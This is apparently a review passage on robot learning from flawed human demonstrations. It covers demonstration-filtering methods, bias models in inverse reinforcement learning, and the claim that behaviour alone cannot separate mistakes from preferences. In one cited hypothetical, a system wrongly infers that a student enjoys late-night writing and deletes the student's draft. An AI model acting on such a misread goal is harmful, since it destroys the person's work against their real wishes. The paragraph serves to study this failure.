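The method also scores each step by its highest similarity to any trusted step, rather than its average similarity to all of them. Suppose a step that closes the gripper has a similarity of 0.9 with one trusted step, which also closes the gripper, and −0.1 with nine others that show the arm reaching. The maximum is 0.9, but the average is zero even though the step is clearly useful. The method then averages these maxima over each demonstration and keeps the demonstrations with the highest averages. When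 the researchers selected single steps instead, they got too many grasps and too little reaching.

This filter removed nearly all the failures in the simulated can task. The researchers also tested it on a real robot picking up a banana, using training data with 60 successes and 40 failures. The policy trained on the filtered data succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best competing filter. Both filters kept 60 demonstrations, the true number of successes, which a user would seldom know. When keeping a different number, the researchers advise trying several sizes, because small sets cover too few situations.

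### Comparisons that disagree

The two studies below tested overlapping methods on robomimic's Square task. Both trained diffusion policies on half of the demonstrations.

| Selection | Sojib and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 87% | 79.7% |
| Random half | not tested | 70.7% |
| DemInf | 89% | not tested |
| CUPID | 77% | 77.2% |
| Spectral score | 90% | 76.0% |
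| Shortest half | not tested | 76.5% |

CUPID's success rate is almost the same in both studies, but it ranked last among the filters in one and slightly ahead of the spectral score in the other. The gap for the full data set is larger than most of the differences between filters, and Xu and colleagues could not explain it.

Sojib and colleagues report average success rates across eight experiments of 58% without filtering, 53% with CUPID, 71% with DemInf and 74% with their own spectral score. Much of the difference comes from a data set recorded by 15 inexperienced operators, where the spectral score raised success on the can task from 31% to 86% and CUPID lowered it to 21%. The main problem in that data is long, hesitant recordings, so a filter that measures length works well on it.

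Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, also warns that filtering by intuitive quality measures sometimes produces worse policies than choosing demonstrations at random. Xu and colleagues found a clear case with a measure they adapted from earlier work, which scores variety in the shape of the hand's path. The 75 Square demonstrations that contributed most to variety gave a success rate of 41.7%, while three random sets of 75 gave 59.8% to 62.5%. On the can task, the success rates were 74.0% with this measure and 94.7% with random selection. Of the 75 Square demonstrations chosen for variety, 51 came from the worse operators and only two from the better ones, because clumsy movements are unusual and so add variety.

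Selecting skilled operators was not enough either. The 75 shortest demonstrations included 60 from the better operators and three from the worse, but a policy trained on them succeeded 63.0% of the time, about the same as one trained on a random 75. The shortest demonstrations may have been so alike that the loss of variety offset the gain in quality.

Influence scores can rank demonstrations differently when the policy is retrained. Agia and colleagues found that 25 to 50 test attempts were enough to settle the ranking on Square, but when Xu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with three separately trained policies, the rankings agreed only weakly, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.31. More attempts with one policy cannot remove the differences between policies. Averaging the three rankings took 36 hours on a graphics processor before any training on the selected data.

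The way researchers measure success can reverse a result. Xu and colleagues first reported the highest success rate at any point during training, with 50 attempts at each point. By that measure, keeping the shortest 75% of demonstrations raised success from 76.7% to 86.7%. They then tested only the final policy from the same training runs, with 200 attempts, and success was 80.5% with the full data and 79.5% with the filtered set. Taking the best of many noisy measurements favours whichever condition fluctuates more. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no filtered set that reliably beat the full data. However, the 75% selected by CUPID reached 82.0%, and a real gain of a few points remains possible.

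#### Choosing demonstrations that complement each other

CUPID scores each demonstration separately, so it can select several that all help in the same way. For example, given three successful attempts, demonstrations A and B might each have influences of 3, 3 and 0 on them, while demonstration C has 0, 0 and 5. The totals are 6, 6 and 5, so picking the top two selects A and B, neither of which influences the third attempt. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for demonstrations that affect different attempts from those affected by the demonstrations already chosen.

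TUCO and CUPID were each used to pick 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations to supplement ten real ones. Averaged over three tasks on a real robot, the success rate was 25.8% with all 1,200, 25.8% with a random 600, 73.3% with CUPID's selection and 85.8% with TUCO's. These gains are far larger than any on Square, probably because much of the simulated data did not suit the real robot. Selection can therefore help a lot when a data set contains many harmful demonstrations, but the harm here came from a mismatch between simulator and robot, not from human error. The ranking of the methods also varied by task. With a filter based on variety, the robot succeeded in 100% of attempts on one task and 10% on another, compared with 80% and 75% with CUPID.

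### Finding bad demonstrations does not guarantee a better policy

Researchers often test a filter by checking whether it ranks good demonstrations above bad ones. The usual measure is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen good demonstration above a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) put known defects into 40% of a set of simulated demonstrations, then measured how well the defects were detected and how well the resulting policy performed.

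A general method for finding outliers scored 0.97 at detecting demonstrations that had shaky movements or stopped early. It scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, on demonstrations in which the gripper opened on the way to the goal and dropped the object. A smoothness measure scored 0.24 on these, meaning it usually rated them above demonstrations that didn't drop the object, because a movement with one wrong command can still look smooth. Bedi chose the two kinds of defect to show this difference between the methods, so the size of the difference is partly by design.

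Two methods detected the drops by comparing the robot's path with other paths, with scores of 0.86 and 0.76. The first raised the policy's success rate from 36.0% to 48.0%, compared with 62.7% on clean data. The second reached only 37.3%.

*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026), a follow-up on a more realistic simulated task, found a wider gap. A bowl was dropped in 64 of the 80 demonstrations, and the policy trained on all of them succeeded 3.3% of the time. Filtering with the best detector, which scored 0.804, gave a policy that succeeded 13.3% of the time, while filtering with a weaker detector, which scored 0.638, gave one that succeeded 90.0% of the time. Each filter kept 60 demonstrations, at least 44 of them bad, because only 16 good ones existed. The policy may have been close to a tipping point at which a few demonstrations determined whether it opened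 the gripper too soon. If so, the success rates exaggerate the difference between the two detectors, but they still show that a detection score is a poor substitute for training the policy.

The same experiment shows that a filter that seems to measure skill may only be measuring the length of the recording. Failed demonstrations ran to the time limit of 500 steps, while successful ones ended at about 325. Before Bedi cut all the recordings to equal length, five measures perfectly separated good demonstrations from bad ones. Afterwards, one of the five scored 0.5 and another 0.44.

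### What filtering can remove

Filters that favour short recordings tend to remove those in which the operator recovers from a mistake, because recoveries such as picking up a dropped nut take time. Sojib and colleagues acknowledge that recordings by inexperienced operators contain useful recoveries, but their score cannot distinguish a recovery from slow work.

Filtering can also remove useful demonstrations of rare situations. If a cup lies on its side in one attempt out of 200, there is a 12% chance that at least one of 25 test attempts will include it, and a 39% chance with 100. When none does, CUPID has no direct evidence that a demonstration of grasping a fallen cup is useful, and may drop it while keeping another ordinary grasp. The success rate in the next 25 attempts would probably not reveal the loss. DemInf could discard the same demonstration because few others resemble it.

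The recycling bin example shows that typical behaviour can easily be mistaken for correct behaviour. Sliding was common and consistent, but it was wrong once the bin changed. Only the test attempts with the altered bin revealed this, because with the original bin CUPID would have had no failures to trace to sliding.

Sojib and colleagues point out that testing a policy trained on unfiltered data can be risky on a real robot, and the policies that might cause damage are the ones that most need curated data. Using a trusted reference set avoids this risk, but someone has to decide which demonstrations to trust. Lee and colleagues also tried using the policy's own attempts as the reference, scoring each demonstration by its similarity to the successes minus its similarity to the failures. On their cabinet-opening task, a policy trained on the selected data performed better than one trained on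 the full set.

These methods score demonstrations by the standard of whoever labels an attempt a success. If an attempt counts as a success whenever the cup reaches the shelf, a demonstration that swings the arm past someone's head on the way can get a high score. If all ten trusted demonstrations stop two centimetres short of the cup, the filter will give higher scores to recordings that do the same.

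## What happens when human errors are systematic?

If every demonstrator stops two centimetres short of the cup, neither a majority vote nor a filter will remove the mistake. Inverse reinforcement learning seems better suited because it estimates what people were trying to do, but it needs a planner, an assumed process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. If the planner leaves out a real bias, the estimated goal usually has to account for the biased behaviour instead.

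### Boltzmann rationality

The most common planner is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person in state s takes action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run reward the person can expect from action a, and the sum runs over all available actions. The parameter β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better action.

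Suppose a firm grasp of the cup is worth 10 and stopping short is worth 8. With β = 1, the operator grasps the cup firmly with probability e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁸), or 88%. With β = 0 the operator chooses at random, and with β = 5 the operator almost never stops short. Serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones. If stopping short were worth 0, an operator with β = 1 would do it about once in 22,000 attempts.

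This formula describes slips fairly well but misjudged distances badly, because it treats every grasp as an independent draw, and an operator who misjudges the distance stops short every time.

### When a mistake looks like a preference

Suppose a system considers two possible goals. A firm grasp is worth 10 and stopping short is worth 8 under the correct goal. The values are swapped under the wrong goal, which assumes the operator likes to leave a gap. With β = 1, each short stop is 7.4 times as probable under the wrong goal, so ten in a row favour the wrong goal by about 485 million to 1.

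Estimating β from the same data doesn't help much. Under the correct goal, the best fit is β = 0, which gives the ten short stops a probability of 1 in 1,024, the same as ten heads in a row. Under the wrong goal, a large β makes them almost certain. The system would therefore infer that the operator is trying to leave gaps and is highly skilled at it.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

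A system that assumes the wrong bias can also misread what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people often do. A system that instead assumed the student overvalued immediate rewards might infer that the student loves writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student could write it again.

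#### Adjusting β

Some researchers keep the Boltzmann formula but make β more flexible. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fits β to simulated people with biases such as myopia and optimism, instead of fixing it at 1. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary with the state, much as ILEED lets expertise vary. A lower β weakens the evidence from a biased choice but can't reverse it. With β = 0.1, ten short stops still favour the wrong goal by 7.4 to 1.

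Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set a separate β for each judgement when they train a language model on people's choices between two answers. Another language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. The estimate depends on the answer the person chose as well as the question, so someone who avoids the trap in a tricky question keeps their full influence.

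In tests where biased choices outnumbered correct ones three to one, a model trained with this method preferred biased answers less often than one trained in the standard way. However, Horter and colleagues simulated the biased choices. With their larger data set, the language model that estimated D got some types of bias backwards, and they needed 20 annotated examples of each type to correct it. The method also relies on the correct choices that remain. If every annotator had made the same biased choices, lowering β would have left almost nothing to learn from.

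### Inferring beliefs and temptations along with preferences

Evans and colleagues add two human failings to the planner, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A person with a false belief might walk to a restaurant without knowing that it has closed. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience.

With k = 1, $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or about $3.44 now, and $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or about $3.23. The person prefers to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the choice is between $100 immediately and $110 the next day. The $110 is now worth 110/2, or $55, so the person takes the $100.

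People can differ in whether they foresee temptation. In one of the paper's examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Her route makes little sense if she wanted doughnuts all along, because another branch was closer to where she started. Evans and colleagues call her "Naive" because she did not foresee the temptation. Beth has similar tastes but is "Sophisticated". She foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop.

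Their method calculates how probable different combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random noise are, given the person's route. For Alice, it infers that she either acts very randomly or is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut shop, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut shop.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one test, 71 people wrote their own explanations of a route like Alice's or Beth's, and the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the model rated highest. In another test, a person went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 subjects agreed. A model without time-inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts.

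That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because 54% of 50 people is 27, close to an even split. Human judgement is also a questionable standard, since people might share a wrong theory of why others give in to temptation. Evans and colleagues themselves call for alternatives to using human judgement as the standard.

### Changing one part of the planner at a time

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, cover a wider range of biases by starting from the Bellman equation, which defines the long-run value V of a state for someone who plans perfectly:

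V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

For each action and each possible next state s′, the equation adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of s′. It then averages these sums for each action, weighted by the probabilities P of the next states. The person takes the action with the highest average. Changing one part of the equation produces one bias.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
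|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Better actions are only more likely | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities P | Likely outcomes seem even likelier | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities P | Good outcomes seem likelier | Optimism |
| Reward r | Losses count more than gains | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future reward | A maximum replaces the sum | Caring only about the best moment |
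| Discount γ | Lower γ, or planning only a few steps ahead | Myopia |

Each bias has an adjustable strength. For the illusion of control, Chan and colleagues raise every probability to a power n and rescale the results so they add up to 1. If a movement works 80% of the time and slips 20% of the time, a person with n = 2 expects it to slip only about 6% of the time.

The experiments used simulated people with these biases because nobody can directly observe a real person's reward function. The system calculated the probability of each possible reward function from a short stretch of behaviour.

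#### A known bias can be informative

When the system had an exact model of the bias, biased behaviour often revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did. In small, randomly generated decision problems, every bias except loss aversion improved inference at some strength, given enough data. Many other strengths, particularly extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result doesn't show that biases usually help.

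A rational person may do the same thing for many different rewards. Suppose one action earns a reward of 0 and another earns either 1 or 2. A rational person always takes the second action, so their choices show only that its reward is positive. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if the reward is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so if we know β, we can infer the size of the reward from how often the person makes mistakes.

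Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. A driver wants to merge into the right lane between two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the system must infer which of four weights the driver gives to speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge between the cars at all four weights. Drivers who plan only three or five steps ahead also merge if they care little about speed, but if they care a lot, they try to overtake the front car by going off the road.

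The table's second column expresses the paper's measure of uncertainty as an equivalent number of equally likely weights. The last two columns come from a different inference method that gives a single estimate of the whole reward. Similarity is 1 when the estimate gives the right relative weights. The score is 1 for the best possible drive and 0 for driving straight ahead at constant speed.

| Steps planned ahead | Weights still possible | Similarity to true reward | Score when driving by the estimate |
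|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The behavior of the driver who planned seven steps ahead was consistent with all four weights, while the most short-sighted driver's behavior ruled out the equivalent of two. A policy cloned from the short-sighted driver would sometimes leave the road, so only a system that infers the reward and then plans better than the driver did would benefit. The system also had each driver's exact planning horizon, and the single-estimate method started its search from the true reward.

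#### Treating a bias as noise

When the system assumed that people were Boltzmann-rational but they had other biases, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess.

In one example, a person walks to a small nearby reward because they plan only a few steps ahead and never notice a larger one farther away. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the distant one, and more behaviour of the same kind increases its confidence in this error. If the system starts with four equally likely candidate rewards, a confident wrong inference can cut the true one's probability from 25% to 1% or less.

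The planner doesn't have to be perfect, though. In many cases, inference with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the Boltzmann assumption. So did inference that confused two forms of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon. This suggests that a system learning from the operator who stops short could gain a lot by accounting for the way people misjudge depth through a single camera, even if it estimates the size of the error poorly.

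### How far does a small error in the model carry?

Chan and colleagues mostly tested large errors in the model of the person, such as treating a myopic person as a noisy one. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked what happens as the model becomes more accurate. A model is misspecified if it differs from how the person really behaves. They measured this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

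#### The worst case

Hong and colleagues proved that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of human behavior can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half of the largest possible.

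Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. The person's true reward favours low numbers, but they wildly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. If the only recorded choice is 1, the system infers that they like high numbers. Yet its model of the person is nearly right on average, because the interval is so narrow that they would almost never choose from it. Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice that the bias would fall exactly on the recorded actions.

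#### When the damage is bounded

The error is limited if the log-probability of each action, plotted against the reward parameter θ, always curves downwards by at least some amount c. This condition is called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that as θ rises, an action that has started to become less likely never becomes more likely again. The theorem then gives

average of (θ_inferred − θ_true)² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

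where the divergence is an average over the states the person visits. At the true reward, the flawed model fits the behaviour worse than a perfect model would, by an amount equal to the divergence. Choosing a different reward can improve the fit by no more than that, and because of the curvature, only rewards close to the inferred one can fit almost as well. The true reward must therefore be close to the inferred one.

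The condition can fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues describe a small navigation task in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The theorem also assumes that perfect knowledge of the person would identify a single reward.

They then bounded the divergence for particular biases. If a person has wrong beliefs about how actions affect the world, the divergence is at most 2|A|R/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in those beliefs, where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. With 5 actions, rewards up to 3 and γ = 0.98, the multiplier is 75,000. Reducing the error in the model therefore reduces the worst possible damage, but the bound is far too loose to show that a particular model is good enough.

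#### Tests with human players

In simulations, the errors in the inferred reward were much smaller than the worst case. Hong and colleagues tested demonstrators in a grid world who were short-sighted or underestimated the risk of slipping. In the game Lunar Lander, they tested demonstrators who misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning. Small differences between the demonstrator and the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the reward.

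Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people and cloned a single policy from them. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. The system had to infer where the pad was. Its model of the player was near-optimal at first. As the researchers mixed more of the cloned human policy into that model, the error in the inferred pad position fell.

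This result is encouraging, but the test moved the model directly towards the right answer, which researchers can't do when they don't know the answer. The test also used a cloned policy in place of the real players, and the reward had only one unknown number. Better models of people will probably lead to better inferences, but a model's average predictions can improve while it still misses the bias that matters for the inference.

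The direction of the error matters too. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 result by Skalse and Abate that the Boltzmann assumption leads to the right behaviour in the long run only if people take the best actions most often. The operator who always stops two centimetres short does not meet this condition, even though the error is small.

### Learning the planner from data

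People have many biases, and nobody has a full list. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner itself, using a neural network that predicts a person's actions from a map and a reward function. After training, they held the network fixed and searched for the reward function that best explained new behaviour.

Inferring both a person's planner and their reward requires extra assumptions, because behaviour alone can't determine them. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one version, they also gave the system the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. In the other, they gave it no rewards but started with a network that planned optimally, assuming that people are fairly good at what they do.

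They tested 12 simulated demonstrators on randomly generated maps. The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner earned using the inferred rewards. "Naive" means the same as it did for Alice.

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn, some rewards known | Learn, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
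| Noisy, no other bias | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Noisy and Naive | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption. The version without known rewards needed the optimal starting point and earned only 2.6% without it.

However, the results in all four columns come from a neural network that plans only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning calculation that assumed no bias, the result for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1%. They concluded that approximate planning hurt performance more than learning the biases helped.

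The exact calculation also scored 96% to 99% for four of the five biased demonstrators without noise, and 87.5% for the myopic one. The biases did little damage in this test, probably because most of these demonstrators still ended up at the best reward on the map, which was all the system needed to find. Chan and colleagues used a stricter test, measuring how much probability the system gave to the true reward. A bias matters more when the system will use the inferred reward in situations where the bias would have changed the outcome.

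#### Choosing a habit

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies. Suppose someone can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. Standard Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day because it treats each day separately. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that the person has a policy π, with probability proportional to exp(βJ(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. Each observed choice makes policies that include it more probable, so the prediction shifts to route A.

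There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that produces a different policy for each setting of a few random numbers. They then predict a person's actions by working out which settings fit that person's actions so far.

They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Standard Boltzmann rationality predicted players' actions no better than random guessing in all three kitchens. The new model predicted them nearly as well as a policy cloned from other people's games, although it used data only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

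The system was given the reward in these tests, so they show only that the model can predict a consistent mistake. Laidlaw and Dragan expect it to help recover the goal behind such a mistake too, but leave that to future work. The cup example suggests why it might. If the operator chooses a way of grasping once, with the same 88% and 12% probabilities, and then sticks to it, ten short stops are no stronger evidence than one. The odds in favour of the wrong goal stay at 7.4 to 1 instead of reaching 485 million to 1, so other evidence could still outweigh them.

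#### Going straight from behaviour to reward

Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to predict the reward from the behaviour, without a planner. They train it on many tasks for which they have both demonstrations and the true reward. On Shah and colleagues' maps, the network came close to the maximum score for every type of demonstrator.

Another experiment used simulated robot arms whose demonstrations were wrong in a consistent way. In the hardest case, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the real target. On a scale where 1 means being at the target and 0 means being no closer than at the start, a policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.93 on average, compared with 0.96 for a policy trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods scored below zero because they moved the arm away from the target.

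Consistent errors were easier to handle than random ones. If an arm always goes to the mirror image of the target, a network that has learned this rule can work out exactly where the target is. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that a known bias can be informative.

The method needs a lot of labelled training data to work well. The best results used 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 states labelled with their true rewards. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, the score fell to 0.50. The method also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistake in training and in use. Programs produced all the demonstrations, so a human operator who judges distance well in the training room but badly in a dim warehouse would be a new and harder test.

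#### Things the person did not notice

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models people who plan well but overlook part of the scene. In a simple driving game, a car on ice slips sideways 40% of the time and may hit a parked car. A driver who tends to ignore ice plans a sensible route, but as if the scene had less ice.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning could not reproduce this driver's behaviour, even when Banerjee and colleagues fitted the amount of noise, the discount factor and a bonus for driving on certain ice. The driver used two patches of ice about equally, while the fitted policy mostly avoided one of them and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A more complicated bonus might have fitted better, but it would still have attributed the behaviour to a preference for ice.

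Banerjee and colleagues' own method estimates how strongly each driver tends to notice or ignore each kind of object. With 1,000 simulated drivers, it estimated biases about ice and traffic cones well, but was less accurate about parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that drivers watched for parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias had little effect on their behaviour. In ten traffic scenes from real roads, about 12 minutes of simulated driving was enough to estimate a driver's biases. Banerjee and colleagues gave the method the true reward and the list of possible biases, and have yet to test it on human drivers.

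Longer observation does not always make up for this missing knowledge. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that some biased people act exactly as unbiased people would in a different environment, so no amount of observation can tell them apart. Changing the rewards they receive, however, can expose a confirmation bias.

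## Can behaviour alone separate a mistake from a preference?

An operator who always stops two centimetres short of the cup may misjudge the distance or may like to leave a gap, and the recordings look the same either way. The methods described so far choose between these explanations by assuming something about how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without such assumptions, a system can't work out both how the person plans and what their reward is from behaviour alone, even if it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

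### Any goal can explain any behaviour

A planner p, which contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs, turns a reward function R into a policy p(R). The system is given the person's policy π and looks for a planner and a reward function with p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. They prove this with a planner that returns π whatever the reward is.

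Suppose the operator can either grasp the cup firmly or stop short. The operator always grasps it firmly when the view of the cup is good and always stops short when the view is poor. Most people would say that the operator wants a firm grasp and makes mistakes when the view is poor. The table compares this explanation with four others that predict the same actions. The last column shows what a robot would do if it maximised the inferred reward.

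| Explanation | Reward | How the operator plans | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 for a firm grasp, 0 for stopping short | Picks the better action with a good view, the worse one with a poor view | Always grasps firmly |
| Reward ignored | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed list of actions | Anything at all |
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever the operator does, 0 otherwise | Always picks the better action | Copies the operator, mistakes included |
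| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever the operator does, 0 otherwise | Always picks the worse action | The opposite of what the operator does |
| Intended, reversed | −1 for a firm grasp, 0 for stopping short | Picks the worse action with a good view, the better one with a poor view | Always stops short |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle explanations degenerate. More recordings can't rule out any of the five, because they agree on every action.

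Not knowing how a person plans makes the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning worse. If we know they plan perfectly, watching them in a wide enough range of environments leaves only harmless uncertainty about their rewards, such as whether every reward should be doubled. If we don't know how they plan, new environments don't necessarily help, because their behaviour could still be explained as following a fixed list of actions, with the new actions added.

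A cautious policy can't guarantee the robot a small loss either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem showing that, for any policy, there is a reward function under which the robot falls short of the best achievable reward by at least half the largest possible shortfall. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a robot facing a single choice between grasping and stopping short can lose up to 2 by choosing wrongly. Tossing a coin reduces the largest expected loss to 1, and no other rule can reduce it further.

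### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The degenerate explanations look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward.

No explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself, because a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward produces the policy. A few extra lines turn the policy into any of the three degenerate explanations, for example by attaching a reward of zero or by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does. All three are therefore within a few lines of the simplest possible explanation. The reversed explanation adds two minus signs to the intended one, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's goals from their exact opposite.

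Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs of both results assume that the programming language can express the necessary steps briefly, as ordinary languages can. But someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the intended explanation and every rival needs an enormous program. Program lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. There is no agreed definition of a "reasonable" language, so the general claim about human policies remains semi-formal.

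The last step, that the intended explanation is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones, is only a conjecture. It is hard to state precisely, since a formal definition of "intended" would come close to solving the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended explanation has to include the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. This effect, known as anchoring, was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Nobody could tell from the prices alone which part was a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds. Despite a very long search, nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting goals from behaviour.

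These arguments leave a gap, because human behaviour is also complicated. If something like a flawed planner pursuing goals produces it, the shortest program for the behaviour may already contain the intended explanation. The degenerate explanations would then contain it plus a few extra lines, and always choosing the shortest explanation would give the right answer. But it is far from clear that human minds divide neatly into a planner and goals. Even if they do, the reversed explanation differs from the intended one by only two minus signs. Many engineers write costs to be minimised, which gives exactly the reversed version, so which of the two is shorter depends on the language the program is written in.

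Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. The degenerate explanations remain simple even when a program's running time is counted as well as its length, according to a proof that Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because each degenerate explanation has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude all three, but not a mixed explanation in which the planner ignores reward in some situations and is fully rational in the rest.

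### The assumptions people share

People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Almost nobody thinks anchoring reveals a real wish to pay prices close to random numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation.

*Normative assumptions*, a blog post about regret, defines a normative assumption as an assumption that favours one of two explanations that predict the same behaviour. Observation can't confirm or refute such an assumption, so the post treats it as part of the definition of what a person wants. One possible normative assumption is that people's expressions of regret are accurate.

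In the post's example, someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. If speaking is just another action, this person might prefer the iPhone and merely enjoy saying those words. Taking the regret at face value rules out that explanation, but the person could still be anti-rational, wanting the sword and trying but failing to lie about it. If the person can also change the odds, keeps working towards the sword and is then pleased to get it, the anti-rational explanation requires more and more exceptions, and a preference for simpler explanations becomes useful again.

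Regret is an imperfect guide because people can hide their feelings, as when someone thanks a relative for a disappointing present. If people are asked which of their statements are sincere, their answers may also be insincere. A companion post, also called *Normative assumptions*, argues that training a system on a database of labelled lies has the same problem, because people have to supply the labels.

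The companion post also describes three hypothetical versions of the anchoring experiment, in which a buyer offers more after hearing a high random number, after a compliment from the seller, or after a compliment that the whole world will see. The post classes the first as a bias, the third as perfectly rational, and the second as somewhere in between. The change in the offer could be the same in all three, so the classification depends on whether people think the cause is worth caring about, and other cultures might classify the cases differently.

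An operator's corrections raise the same difficulty. If the operator says "short again" and moves the gripper forward, most people would call the first movement a mistake. But the whole sequence also fits a fully rational operator who is rewarded for stopping, complaining and then moving forward. This explanation seems implausible only if we already assume that people usually correct towards what they want.

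Evidence about how a person's brain reaches a decision might help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand, while Bob is betting as though his is stronger. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two motives are opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same call through different calculations, so examining Alice's algorithm could reveal which one she has. This would work only if we knew what each part of the algorithm represented, which is hard to determine in a human brain.

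#### Assuming less, and learning less

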